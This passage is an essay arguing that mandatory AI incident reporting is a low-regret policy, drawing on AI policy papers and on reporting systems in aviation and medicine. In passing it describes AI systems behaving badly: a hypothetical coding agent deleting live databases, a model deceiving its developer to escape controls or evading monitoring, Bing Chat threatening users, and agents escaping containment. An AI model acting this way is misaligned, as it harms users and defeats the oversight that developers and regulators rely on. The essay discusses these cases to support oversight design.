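# Mandatory AI incident reporting as a low-regret source of warning

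## What mandatory reporting is and why it is called low-regret

Mandatory AI incident reporting legally requires companies that build or run artificial intelligence systems to tell a public authority when a system causes serious harm or, under some laws, when it behaves dangerously without hurting anyone. The law defines which events count, usually sets a deadline, and penalizes companies that fail to report. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had reporting systems, but they are new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists only China and the European Union as having mandates, as of July 2025, for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that handle many kinds of task. The Chinese rule it cites requires companies to report illegal content. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers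 of the most capable models to report what both states call a "critical safety incident".

Supporters often call mandatory incident reporting low-regret because they expect it to yield useful warnings whichever view of AI's dangers proves right, and to impose little burden if the fears prove wrong. If they are correct, a legislature can act without first settling how dangerous AI is.

### Hazards, near misses and harm

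Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes a general-purpose AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A hypothetical accident of the same kind shows the stages that safety researchers distinguish. In this example, a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, tends to respond to certain errors by wiping the database and starting again. That tendency is a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm. It does no damage while the agent works on a test copy. Then a company connects the agent to its live customer records. The hazard is now in an environment where it can cause harm, which Wei and Heim call a situation. If the agent issues the delete command and a permission check blocks it, the event is a near miss. If the same command deletes the records at a second company without that check, the event is a harm event.

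"Incident" here covers the last two, so it means an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. The blocked deletion may also be a precursor, which is a smaller failure that comes before a possible disaster and shares its causes. The case for collecting near misses depends on those shared causes. Investigators at the first company can learn nearly as much about the agent's flaw as investigators at the second, and their records are still intact.

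The definitions in use differ on whether the blocked deletion counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside government, includes "near harm" as well as harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has already happened, so the blocked deletion would fall outside both definitions. California's law sits between the two approaches. Most of its reportable events involve death, injury or other realised harm, but one of them, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, need not have hurt anybody. Sidhu and colleagues also note that there is no settled rule for whether the same flaw triggering in a thousand deployments of one model is one incident or a thousand. A regulator that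 wants to calculate an incident rate needs such a rule, as well as a measure of total use to divide the count by.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, from pesticides to dams, and sorted the choices into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm |
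| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside organisations, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Stage reached | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with others, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

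The goal of a reporting system determines much of the rest of its design. A system built for learning needs people to report candidly. The engineer who set up the agent is probably the person best placed to explain why it tried to delete the records, but has little reason to volunteer this to an agency that can fine the company for it. If the goal is accountability, the system needs names, evidence and the power to punish. Wei and Heim report that few systems try to serve both goals, because the goals require opposite choices, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build more than one system.

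One way around the conflict is to change who receives the report. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, an arrangement that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites as a way to encourage reporting. Another way is a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a timely and honest report to punish the person or company that made it. There is still a case for making reporting mandatory under either arrangement, since a company with nothing to fear from the regulator may prefer silence because it worries about customers, competitors and courts.

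Reporting also depends on who knows enough to report. Pesticides are a useful example in Wei and Heim's review because the harm appears far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all report information to overlapping systems. General-purpose AI has a similarly long chain, in which one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. The California report, which a working group of academics wrote at the governor's request, therefore recommends requiring developers to report and giving users a voluntary channel.

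A duty to report to an authority also differs from a duty to publish. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that a confidential report can include more detail than a public one without exposing trade secrets or giving information to attackers. Publication lets academics and journalists examine the material too. Winter and Bullock see the two duties as complementary. They would have reports go to the national government because individual American states generally lack the capacity to secure and use such information.

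### Where the idea of low regret comes from

The term "low-regret" is used in the study of decisions under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the odds of different futures or even on the right model for estimating them. In this field, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. A low-regret policy keeps regret small in every future under consideration, though it may not be the best choice in any of them.

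Climate adaptation gave the low-regret idea much of its practical form. Drains and housing built today will last for decades, and climate models disagree about the climate over that time. The economist Stéphane Hallegatte argued in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) that planners should build infrastructure that copes with a range of climates instead of optimising for one projection. The first of his five methods is to choose "no-regret" strategies, which pay off even if the climate does not change. His slides (2010) give better building norms and most measures against natural disasters as examples. They also describe builders in Paris, who had to decide in 2010 whether to prepare for climate change, although better information might arrive in 2025. Preparing would waste the investment if the change never came, but not preparing would lead to discomfort, higher energy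 bills and expensive retrofitting if it did.

Climate adaptation planners distinguish between "no-regret" and "low-regret" options, which people discussing AI tend to conflate. *Degrees of Change*, a report by Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, uses "no-regret" for options that reduce risks people already face, and "low-regret" for options whose costs are low or negligible, so that little is lost if they turn out to be unnecessary. Mandatory AI reporting can be defended as no-regret on the grounds that reports of current incidents, such as deleted databases and chatbot-assisted frauds, are worth having for their own sake. Calling it low-regret is a separate defence, based only on the low cost of requiring reports.

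The low cost of a reporting duty limits a government's regret only if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. If the fears are justified and the duty produces no usable warning, the government will have much to regret, because another policy would have done far better. Advocates of reporting therefore have to show both that it works and that it costs little.

Research on climate adaptation offers one more precedent for treating information as a policy in its own right. In *Weathering climate change*, Fankhauser, Smith and Tol include better information, along with flexibility and resilience, as part of a sensible response to an uncertain climate. But unlike building drains, measuring rainfall helps only if somebody later changes the drains.

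### Who makes the claim for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who doubt the catastrophic scenarios, give the plainest statement of the low-regret idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that people and organisations can remain in control of it. They reject putting a probability on disaster and then weighing expected costs against expected benefits. Car insurers can look at past accidents and poker players can calculate from the deck, but there is no record or precise model of AI catastrophe. They want policies to be robust, meaning that they stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

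Quite a few policies fail that test. Restricting who may hold powerful AI could help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but it would also concentrate the market and so worsen the ordinary risks that worry Narayanan and Kapoor more. Encouraging companies to release their models openly could reduce that concentration but make a superintelligence harder to contain. Requirements to report adverse events, the medical term for much the same thing as incidents, pass the test. The essay lists them with early warning systems and whistleblower protections among the "no regret" measures that help whatever the future of AI. It also identifies a gap that mandatory reporting might fill, which is that the AI Incident Database draws on news stories and so misses failures that don't make the news.

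Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) come from nearly the opposite direction in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, fearing that governments will wait too long for proof of harm. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process regulation, which limits how they go about it (like a rule on nutrition labels). Poor understanding of a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because documents and reports improve understanding. Incident reporting is the last of the fifteen objectives they propose, all of which they call process-based and "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that nobody has to decide beforehand which danger is real.

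Goodwill is not enough to make companies report incidents. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind it. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opponent can later use the memo in court. Without a legal requirement, a firm that documents its own hazards takes on a risk that a less careful firm avoids.

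"Risk-agnostic" is slightly too strong a term for incident reporting in particular. Lawmakers have to specify which events must be reported, and in doing so they choose among risks. A definition limited to deaths and wrecked infrastructure will miss a model that quietly evades its developer's monitoring. If the definition covers only that kind of evasion, it will miss a chatbot that gives patients bad advice.

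In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) that made the agreement between the two camps explicit. Three of the signatories had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses humanity. Their median forecasts for when AI would match top human experts at virtually everything were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Even so, all of them endorsed "transparency, auditing, and reporting".

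The statement supports a legal duty to report incidents only indirectly. On reporting, its signatories ask developers to publish detailed accounts of why they believe their systems are safe, which are not incident reports. In a later passage on the danger of secret and rapid progress, they call for information about relevant safety incidents to flow quickly from companies to the public. They do not propose a duty to notify a government of defined events by a deadline, but they share the premise that information about incidents would be useful in either future.

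Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They list reporting requirements, including incident reporting, among the measures that build this capacity with negligible harm to innovation. Agencies need years to learn how to collect and protect sensitive technical information, so an agency that starts only when the danger is obvious will do the job badly. After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, where Winter and Bullock also work, said that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate.

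These advocates offer weak evidence that incident reporting would be a small burden. Winter and Bullock's example is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Casper and colleagues describe a burden as practically negligible, but they mean the burden of registering very large models. The volume of paperwork is predictable in both cases, whereas the volume of incident reports depends on how often things go wrong and how broadly the law defines an incident. It could be a handful a year or many thousands.

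### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The main intellectual resistance to early AI regulation has come from people who want policy to rest on evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues (2024), is the text that critics of this position most often have in mind. It appeared while California was debating SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. It argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. It warns that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

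Casper and colleagues see the article as part of a broad coalition whose language can delay action, whatever the coalition's intentions. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also demanded more science before anyone acted. They also call the article's milestones too vague to be workable and object that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

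The two sides hold similar positions on incident reporting, however. The 2024 article calls for an early warning mechanism "as soon as possible", which should enable adverse event reporting after a model's release, to document how people misuse AI and with what consequences. Its high evidentiary bar applies to highly committal policy, and a duty to file reports commits a government to little. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the call for incident reporting in a footnote, but fairly complain that the article gives regulators no particular role in it. The article doesn't specify who should receive the warnings, or say that the law should require anyone to send them.

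The California report, of which Rishi Bommasani was also a lead writer, closed most of that gap nine months later by recommending a government-run system and a mandatory duty for developers to report. It also argues that reporting lets regulators learn of harms nobody predicted without having to list every possible danger in advance, which answers the evidence-based objection on its own terms. The remaining dispute is over what reporting might lead to. Opponents may fear that it will lead to heavier rules, but Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about what it consumes.

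Support is broad, but the documents are less independent than they might appear because several share contributors. Narayanan signed the 2024 article and reviewed a draft of the California report. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, signed the article, advised on the California report and co-wrote Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief arguing that a reporting system need not require massive new spending or a new agency. Both of Ho's co-authors on that brief also helped write the California report. Much of the academic case therefore comes from a fairly small group of people, and it relies mainly on the record of other industries.

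### Four conditions

The claim can be tested against that record. It holds only if warning events occur before the worst harm does, people recognise and report them, someone acts on the reports, and the burden of reporting stays small.

Whether warnings occur depends on how AI fails. Wei and Heim appeal to normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually produce severe accidents. An agent that deletes databases will probably have some near misses first. But Casper and colleagues describe an older pattern from engineering, in which a dam or a power plant runs for years with visible benefits and no sign of major harm, and then fails suddenly. If AI fails this way, a reporting law will have no precursors to collect.

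Recognizing an incident can be difficult. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and they find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Even a company that spots an event may not report it. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues notes that some evidence suggests low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. The reporting rate, the share of reportable events that people report, is usually unknown because nobody has a list of the unreported ones.

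Reports also need to reach someone with the staff to investigate and the authority to respond. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

The California report argues that reporting costs companies money only when something goes wrong, though it concedes that agencies may find the reports expensive to analyse. It recommends starting with a narrow set of tightly defined harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes brought in so many irrelevant reports that the patterns that justify an investigation were hard to see. But a duty that covered only deaths and large losses, though inexpensive to run, would not require the company whose permission check stopped the deletion to report it.

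## Aviation: near-miss reports and the warnings that were not used

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century, and the practice grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, when a controller cleared the crew for the approach without assigning an altitude. The pilots thought this allowed them to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much nearer the runway. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board. Werfelman (2024) recounts the accident in a retrospective for the Flight Safety Foundation.

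Six weeks earlier, according to NASA, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate on the same approach. After landing, the pilots worked out what they had done and reported it through an anonymous safety programme that their airline had started that January. United raised the matter with the Dulles tower and sent its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude. But United had no way of sharing the warning with pilots at other airlines (General Aviation News, 2012).

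The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had some warning. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, says that United told the FAA about the incident and that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970, calling the confusion over such clearances potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, then cancelled it the following June. After the crash, witnesses told investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

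### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA first responded by announcing its own reporting programme in May 1975. According to General Aviation News, nobody submitted a report. A pilot who used the programme would have been admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licence. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA sponsors and NASA runs. NASA has expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots.

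A pilot who climbs through an assigned altitude, forcing a controller to turn another aircraft away, can send NASA a report, with contact details so that an analyst can ask questions. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, describes what happens next. Subject experts screen the report for hazards and alert the relevant organisations to anything critical. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details (the airport may appear as "ZZZ"), code the event by type and add it to a public database that goes back to 1988. One issue of NASA's newsletter lists recent alerts about a failed autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747 and ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana.

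Reporters get two kinds of protection. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the report itself in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will also waive the fine or licence suspension, though it may still record the violation. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, and the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have revealed a lack of competence. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it, and many pilots know ASRS mainly as a source of immunity.

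Annual reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 over the programme's early decades, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and in recent years there have been roughly 100,000 a year. The number of voluntary reports depends on how many people fly and how willing they are to report, as well as on how often things go wrong, so this increase does not mean that flying became thirty times more dangerous. When the FAA and NASA reviewed the programme's alerts, they found that the process needed improvement, and the programme's own immunity and confidentiality rules were a main obstacle to improving it. Once NASA has removed the names, an outside engineer cannot contact the person who filed the report for more detail.

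The model has spread within the industry. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes programmes that individual airlines run for their own pilots, with limited immunity from the FAA. Managers, union representatives and safety officials review the pilots' reports together. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

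### The European duty to report

Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* traces mandatory reporting in Britain to 1964, when the airworthiness authority began to require reports of defects. EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires captains, air traffic staff, maintenance engineers, airport managers, ground handlers and others in specified jobs to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. A companion regulation lists the events, so a captain does not have to work out from scratch whether something counts.

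The individual has 72 hours from learning of the event to report it, normally to an employer, and the organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Every country must also run a voluntary reporting system for events outside the mandatory list.

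The regulation gives reporters much the same assurance that the FAA gives American pilots. Unless criminal law applies, national authorities may not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they learned of only from a report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. European legislators evidently did not expect people who feared punishment to report just because the law required it.

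The United States also has mandatory reporting. Air traffic controllers must report certain events by the end of their shift, including many in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In practice, the voluntary and mandatory systems differ less than their names suggest, because both rely on someone who was there deciding to report what happened.

### Measuring how much goes unreported

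A regulator needs a second record of the same events to estimate the reporting rate. If airlines' maintenance logs list a hundred bird strikes and the official database contains sixty of them, the rate is about 60%, provided the logs are a fair sample.

Wildlife strikes suit this method unusually well. Richard Dolbeer, a biologist who studied the FAA's strike database, estimated in 2015 that it captured 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft. Reporting was mostly voluntary, so the high rate isn't evidence that a legal duty is necessary. A bird that hits an aircraft often leaves blood, feathers or a dent, and its remains may turn up on the runway. Reporting a strike doesn't require anyone to admit an error, and several people may notice it independently. Wei and Heim, who cite the study, add that at least ten other systems supplemented the main source of reports. Air traffic employees supplied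 7% of the records and added detail to another 7% that others had already reported.

Few AI incidents share these features. A deleted database leaves evidence and has an obvious victim, but if a model gives a patient subtly bad advice, perhaps nobody will reread the chat log, and the company best placed to find the error may be liable for it.

### Do near misses predict disasters?

People who link small accidents to large ones usually cite Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he wrote that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers came to draw these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the tip.

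Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, disputed that inference in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check the ratio, because the original case files are lost, and Heinrich described them differently from one edition of his book to the next. Manuele also argued that many severe injuries have different causes from minor ones, such as non-routine work. A factory could eliminate cut fingers without making an explosion less likely.

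There is better support for the more modest claim that near misses and disasters of the same type tend to share causes, whatever their relative numbers. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested this on British railways in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), comparing 21 kinds of cause across near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. Only three kinds appeared in significantly different proportions. This is qualified support from one industry, but the two flights at Dulles fit the pattern closely, because both crews misread the same chart after the same sort of clearance.

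If near misses and accidents share causes, an agency should study what caused each near miss and be wary of using the total to predict accidents. Nuclear regulators already work this way when they estimate how much a given failure raised the chance of damage to a reactor core. The distinction mattered a great deal in Washington, where the FAA had plenty of near-miss data.

### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

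On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac's east bank. The jet's approach to runway 33 crossed that path. A helicopter flying directly over the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

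The NTSB's final report counts 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. In March 2025 FlightGlobal quoted Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report attributes the counts to radar. The people involved filed far fewer than 15,214 reports.

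| Source | What it contained about the airport | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, shared data programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic arm, shared data programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic arm, shared data programme |
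| ASRS | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |
| Automated risk alerts from radar | 874 alerts, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA air traffic arm, shared data programme |
| Radar archive for helicopter routes 1 and 4 | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic arm |

The "shared data programme" pools safety data from the FAA, airlines and other contributors, and the Army did not take part in it.

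These figures give a rough idea of what share of close encounters were reported. The radar archive shows an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, the distance in the FAA's definition of a near midair collision, or about 67 a year. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 in 2024. The yearly averages from the civilian reporting systems, including an older FAA database of near midair collisions, add up to about 30 reports, some of them duplicates. Even if each report described a different encounter within 500 feet, more than half of those encounters went unreported. The periods don't match exactly, and many pilots had probably agreed to keep clear of the other aircraft by eye (a routine arrangement called visual separation) and saw nothing worth reporting.

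About one in 1,900 of the mandatory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter, so an analyst had to know what to look for. The reports were also incomplete. A safety specialist who had worked at the tower told investigators that aircraft often came closer than the rules allowed, that most of these events went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad".

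### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The helicopter operators mostly did not know there was a problem. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system detects a helicopter without the same equipment, the airline crew hears a warning and the helicopter crew may never learn of it. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters were setting off these warnings. Defense Department policy required the Army to have a programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but the Army had none because nobody had funded it. Such a programme would probably have revealed that 49% of helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar measurements.

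The FAA's air traffic arm had nearly all the civilian evidence. Its automated tool produced 874 alerts for the area in three years, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same events. An encounter could be dangerous even when everyone followed every procedure, particularly when a helicopter pilot had accepted responsibility for staying clear.

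Comparing airports would not have helped much. From 2020 to early 2025, collision-avoidance systems issued commands to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. But the equipment suppresses these commands close to the ground to avoid false alarms during landing, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The rate accounted for the number of flights, but it made the airport look safer than average because it could not capture conflicts at such low altitudes. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

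After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers at the tower proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled raising the idea again in later years, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the proposals or of any reply. The group later used the automated alerts to identify three places where a collision was most likely, including the one where it eventually happened, and asked the FAA to mark them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its chart specifications reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

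So people had recorded the precursor, analysed it and proposed a remedy more than a decade before the crash. The failures Homendy describes came after that proposal, in an organisation where some staff feared retaliation and would speak to investigators only when they had retired or were about to. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks of the accident. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk in the probable cause. The board now wants the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved.

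Judging aviation reporting by this case alone would be unfair, because investigators write long reports about warnings that failed, while a warning that succeeds may leave only a corrected taxiway sign. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades these systems have operated, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment also improved, and no one has cleanly separated the contribution of reporting from theirs.

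### What carries over to AI

The AI Incident Database took aviation as an explicit model, aiming to give developers the kind of shared record that airlines have. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database's 962 incidents and concluded that it falls short of that aim, because the news stories it draws on seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid repeating the failure. The database's editors invited developers and deployers to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response. The incidents with enough detail tend to be transport accidents, because official investigators publish their findings.

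Independent investigation is probably the hardest part of the aviation model to reproduce for AI. The NTSB could question controllers under oath, reconstruct both flights and criticise the FAA by name. It has no regulatory programme to defend. An AI agency would have to take a developer's explanation largely on trust unless the law let it inspect logs and interview staff as well as receive reports.

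Aviation reports also come from people who know what should have happened. A licensed pilot with a chart and an assigned altitude can report that the aircraft was 300 feet too low. A person using a coding agent may have given it a vague instruction in an environment its developer has never seen. If the agent deletes a directory, even an expert may need time to tell whether this was a malfunction, a reasonable reading of the request or the user's mistake. Professional users and developers' own staff are the nearest equivalent to flight crews, so a system that depends on the general public will yield less information per report.

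The NTSB also had flight counts, so it could divide 15,214 encounters by 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the airport and get a rate of 1.6%. AI developers know how many hours their agents run and how many requests they handle, but outsiders generally do not, so they can't calculate a similar rate from incident reports alone. A law could remove this difference by requiring developers to report usage figures along with incidents.

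An AI reporting law could fairly easily copy aviation's use of a neutral recipient like NASA. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) lists the model's use in other fields among three topics on the programme's agenda. Immunity would be harder to adapt for AI developers, because ASRS protects an individual's licence from one regulator and developers have more than the regulator to fear. An individual engineer at an AI company is closer to the pilot's position and could benefit from similar protection.

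AI developers that keep logs of what their systems do can use them somewhat like radar data, searching for blocked deletions and attempts to evade controls that no user noticed. The Washington data suggest that such a search could find several times as many events as people report. They also suggest that the search will achieve little if reviewers ask only whether a rule was broken, or if a developer fixes its own agent without telling other companies exposed to the same flaw, roughly as United did in October 1974.

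Most reporting laws set deadlines for the people who report. Nobody had a deadline for answering the controllers at Reagan National. An AI law could require the agency to respond to a serious warning within a fixed period and to give reasons if it decides to do nothing. Regulation 376/2014 already sets a timetable for organisations to analyse their staff's reports, and setting one for the agency as well would cost little beyond the staff needed to read the reports properly.

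## Medicines: finding signals when most harms go unreported

Investigators at Reagan National could check reports against radar, but drug regulators rarely have such a check, because most harmful reactions happen in homes and clinics, where a doctor can easily mistake them for the illness being treated. Regulators have still spent about sixty years learning to draw warnings from very incomplete reports.

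The first national reporting schemes followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most distinctively missing or shortened limbs, in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. The German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, after Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had traced a series of cases to the drug. The next month William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to The Lancet that about 1.5% of babies normally had congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe ones. He asked whether other readers had seen the same thing. A doctor who had delivered one such baby had little reason to suspect a sedative, and no office could compare that case with those seen by other doctors.

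Governments then created such offices, starting with the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The British scheme, which began in 1964, is called the Yellow Card after the colour of its original paper form. Congress also reacted to the disaster, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved thalidomide. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, traces the American reporting duty to the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

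### Who must report and who may

The legal duty to report in the United States still falls on manufacturers. A company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report voluntarily through a programme called MedWatch. According to Gailmard and colleagues, health professionals who do so are protected from civil liability. Britain and many other countries have similar rules, though some also require doctors to report. Wei and Heim suggest MedWatch as one possible template for AI because it is a single system with different forms for different kinds of reporter.

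Mandatory reporting in this system depends on voluntary reporting. A manufacturer doesn't treat patients, so it can pass on only what doctors, patients and researchers tell it. Penalties may stop a company from hiding those accounts, but they can't make it report a reaction that nobody has connected with its drug. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is better placed because it can keep logs of what the model did, but a company that releases a model for others to download has to rely on what others tell it, much as a drug maker does.

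*Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* counts almost 22 million reports in the FDA's drug database between 2014 and 2024, including 11.5 million of serious reactions and a further 1.8 million of deaths. That is about two million reports a year, or twenty times as many as American aviation's voluntary system receives. A report of a death means somebody suspected the drug or thought the connection worth recording. Many of these patients were very ill and would have died anyway.

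### How much goes unreported

Researchers estimate the reporting rate for medicines much as Dolbeer did for bird strikes. They might go through every patient's notes on a hospital ward, list the drug reactions they find, and check how many were reported to the national scheme. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%, and even at 82%, regulators heard about fewer than one reaction in five.

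Serious reactions were better reported in some settings, but not in all. In five studies of general practice, doctors failed to report a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, a median of 95% of serious reactions went unreported. In another 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, which ought to be the easiest cases to recognise, the median was 85%.

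The review is twenty years old, and online forms and reporting by patients have since made it easier to file a report. Later results vary widely by place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. It also describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of about 27 (4%).

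These rates are far below the 91% that Dolbeer estimated for bird strikes, although both kinds of report are largely voluntary. Difficulty recognizing drug reactions probably explains the gap as much as unwillingness to report them. A bird strike is usually obvious, while a doctor whose patient develops a rash has to suspect the drug, rule out other causes and find the time to fill in a form. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many signals still begin with a clinician deciding that an event might matter.

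### Finding a signal without a denominator

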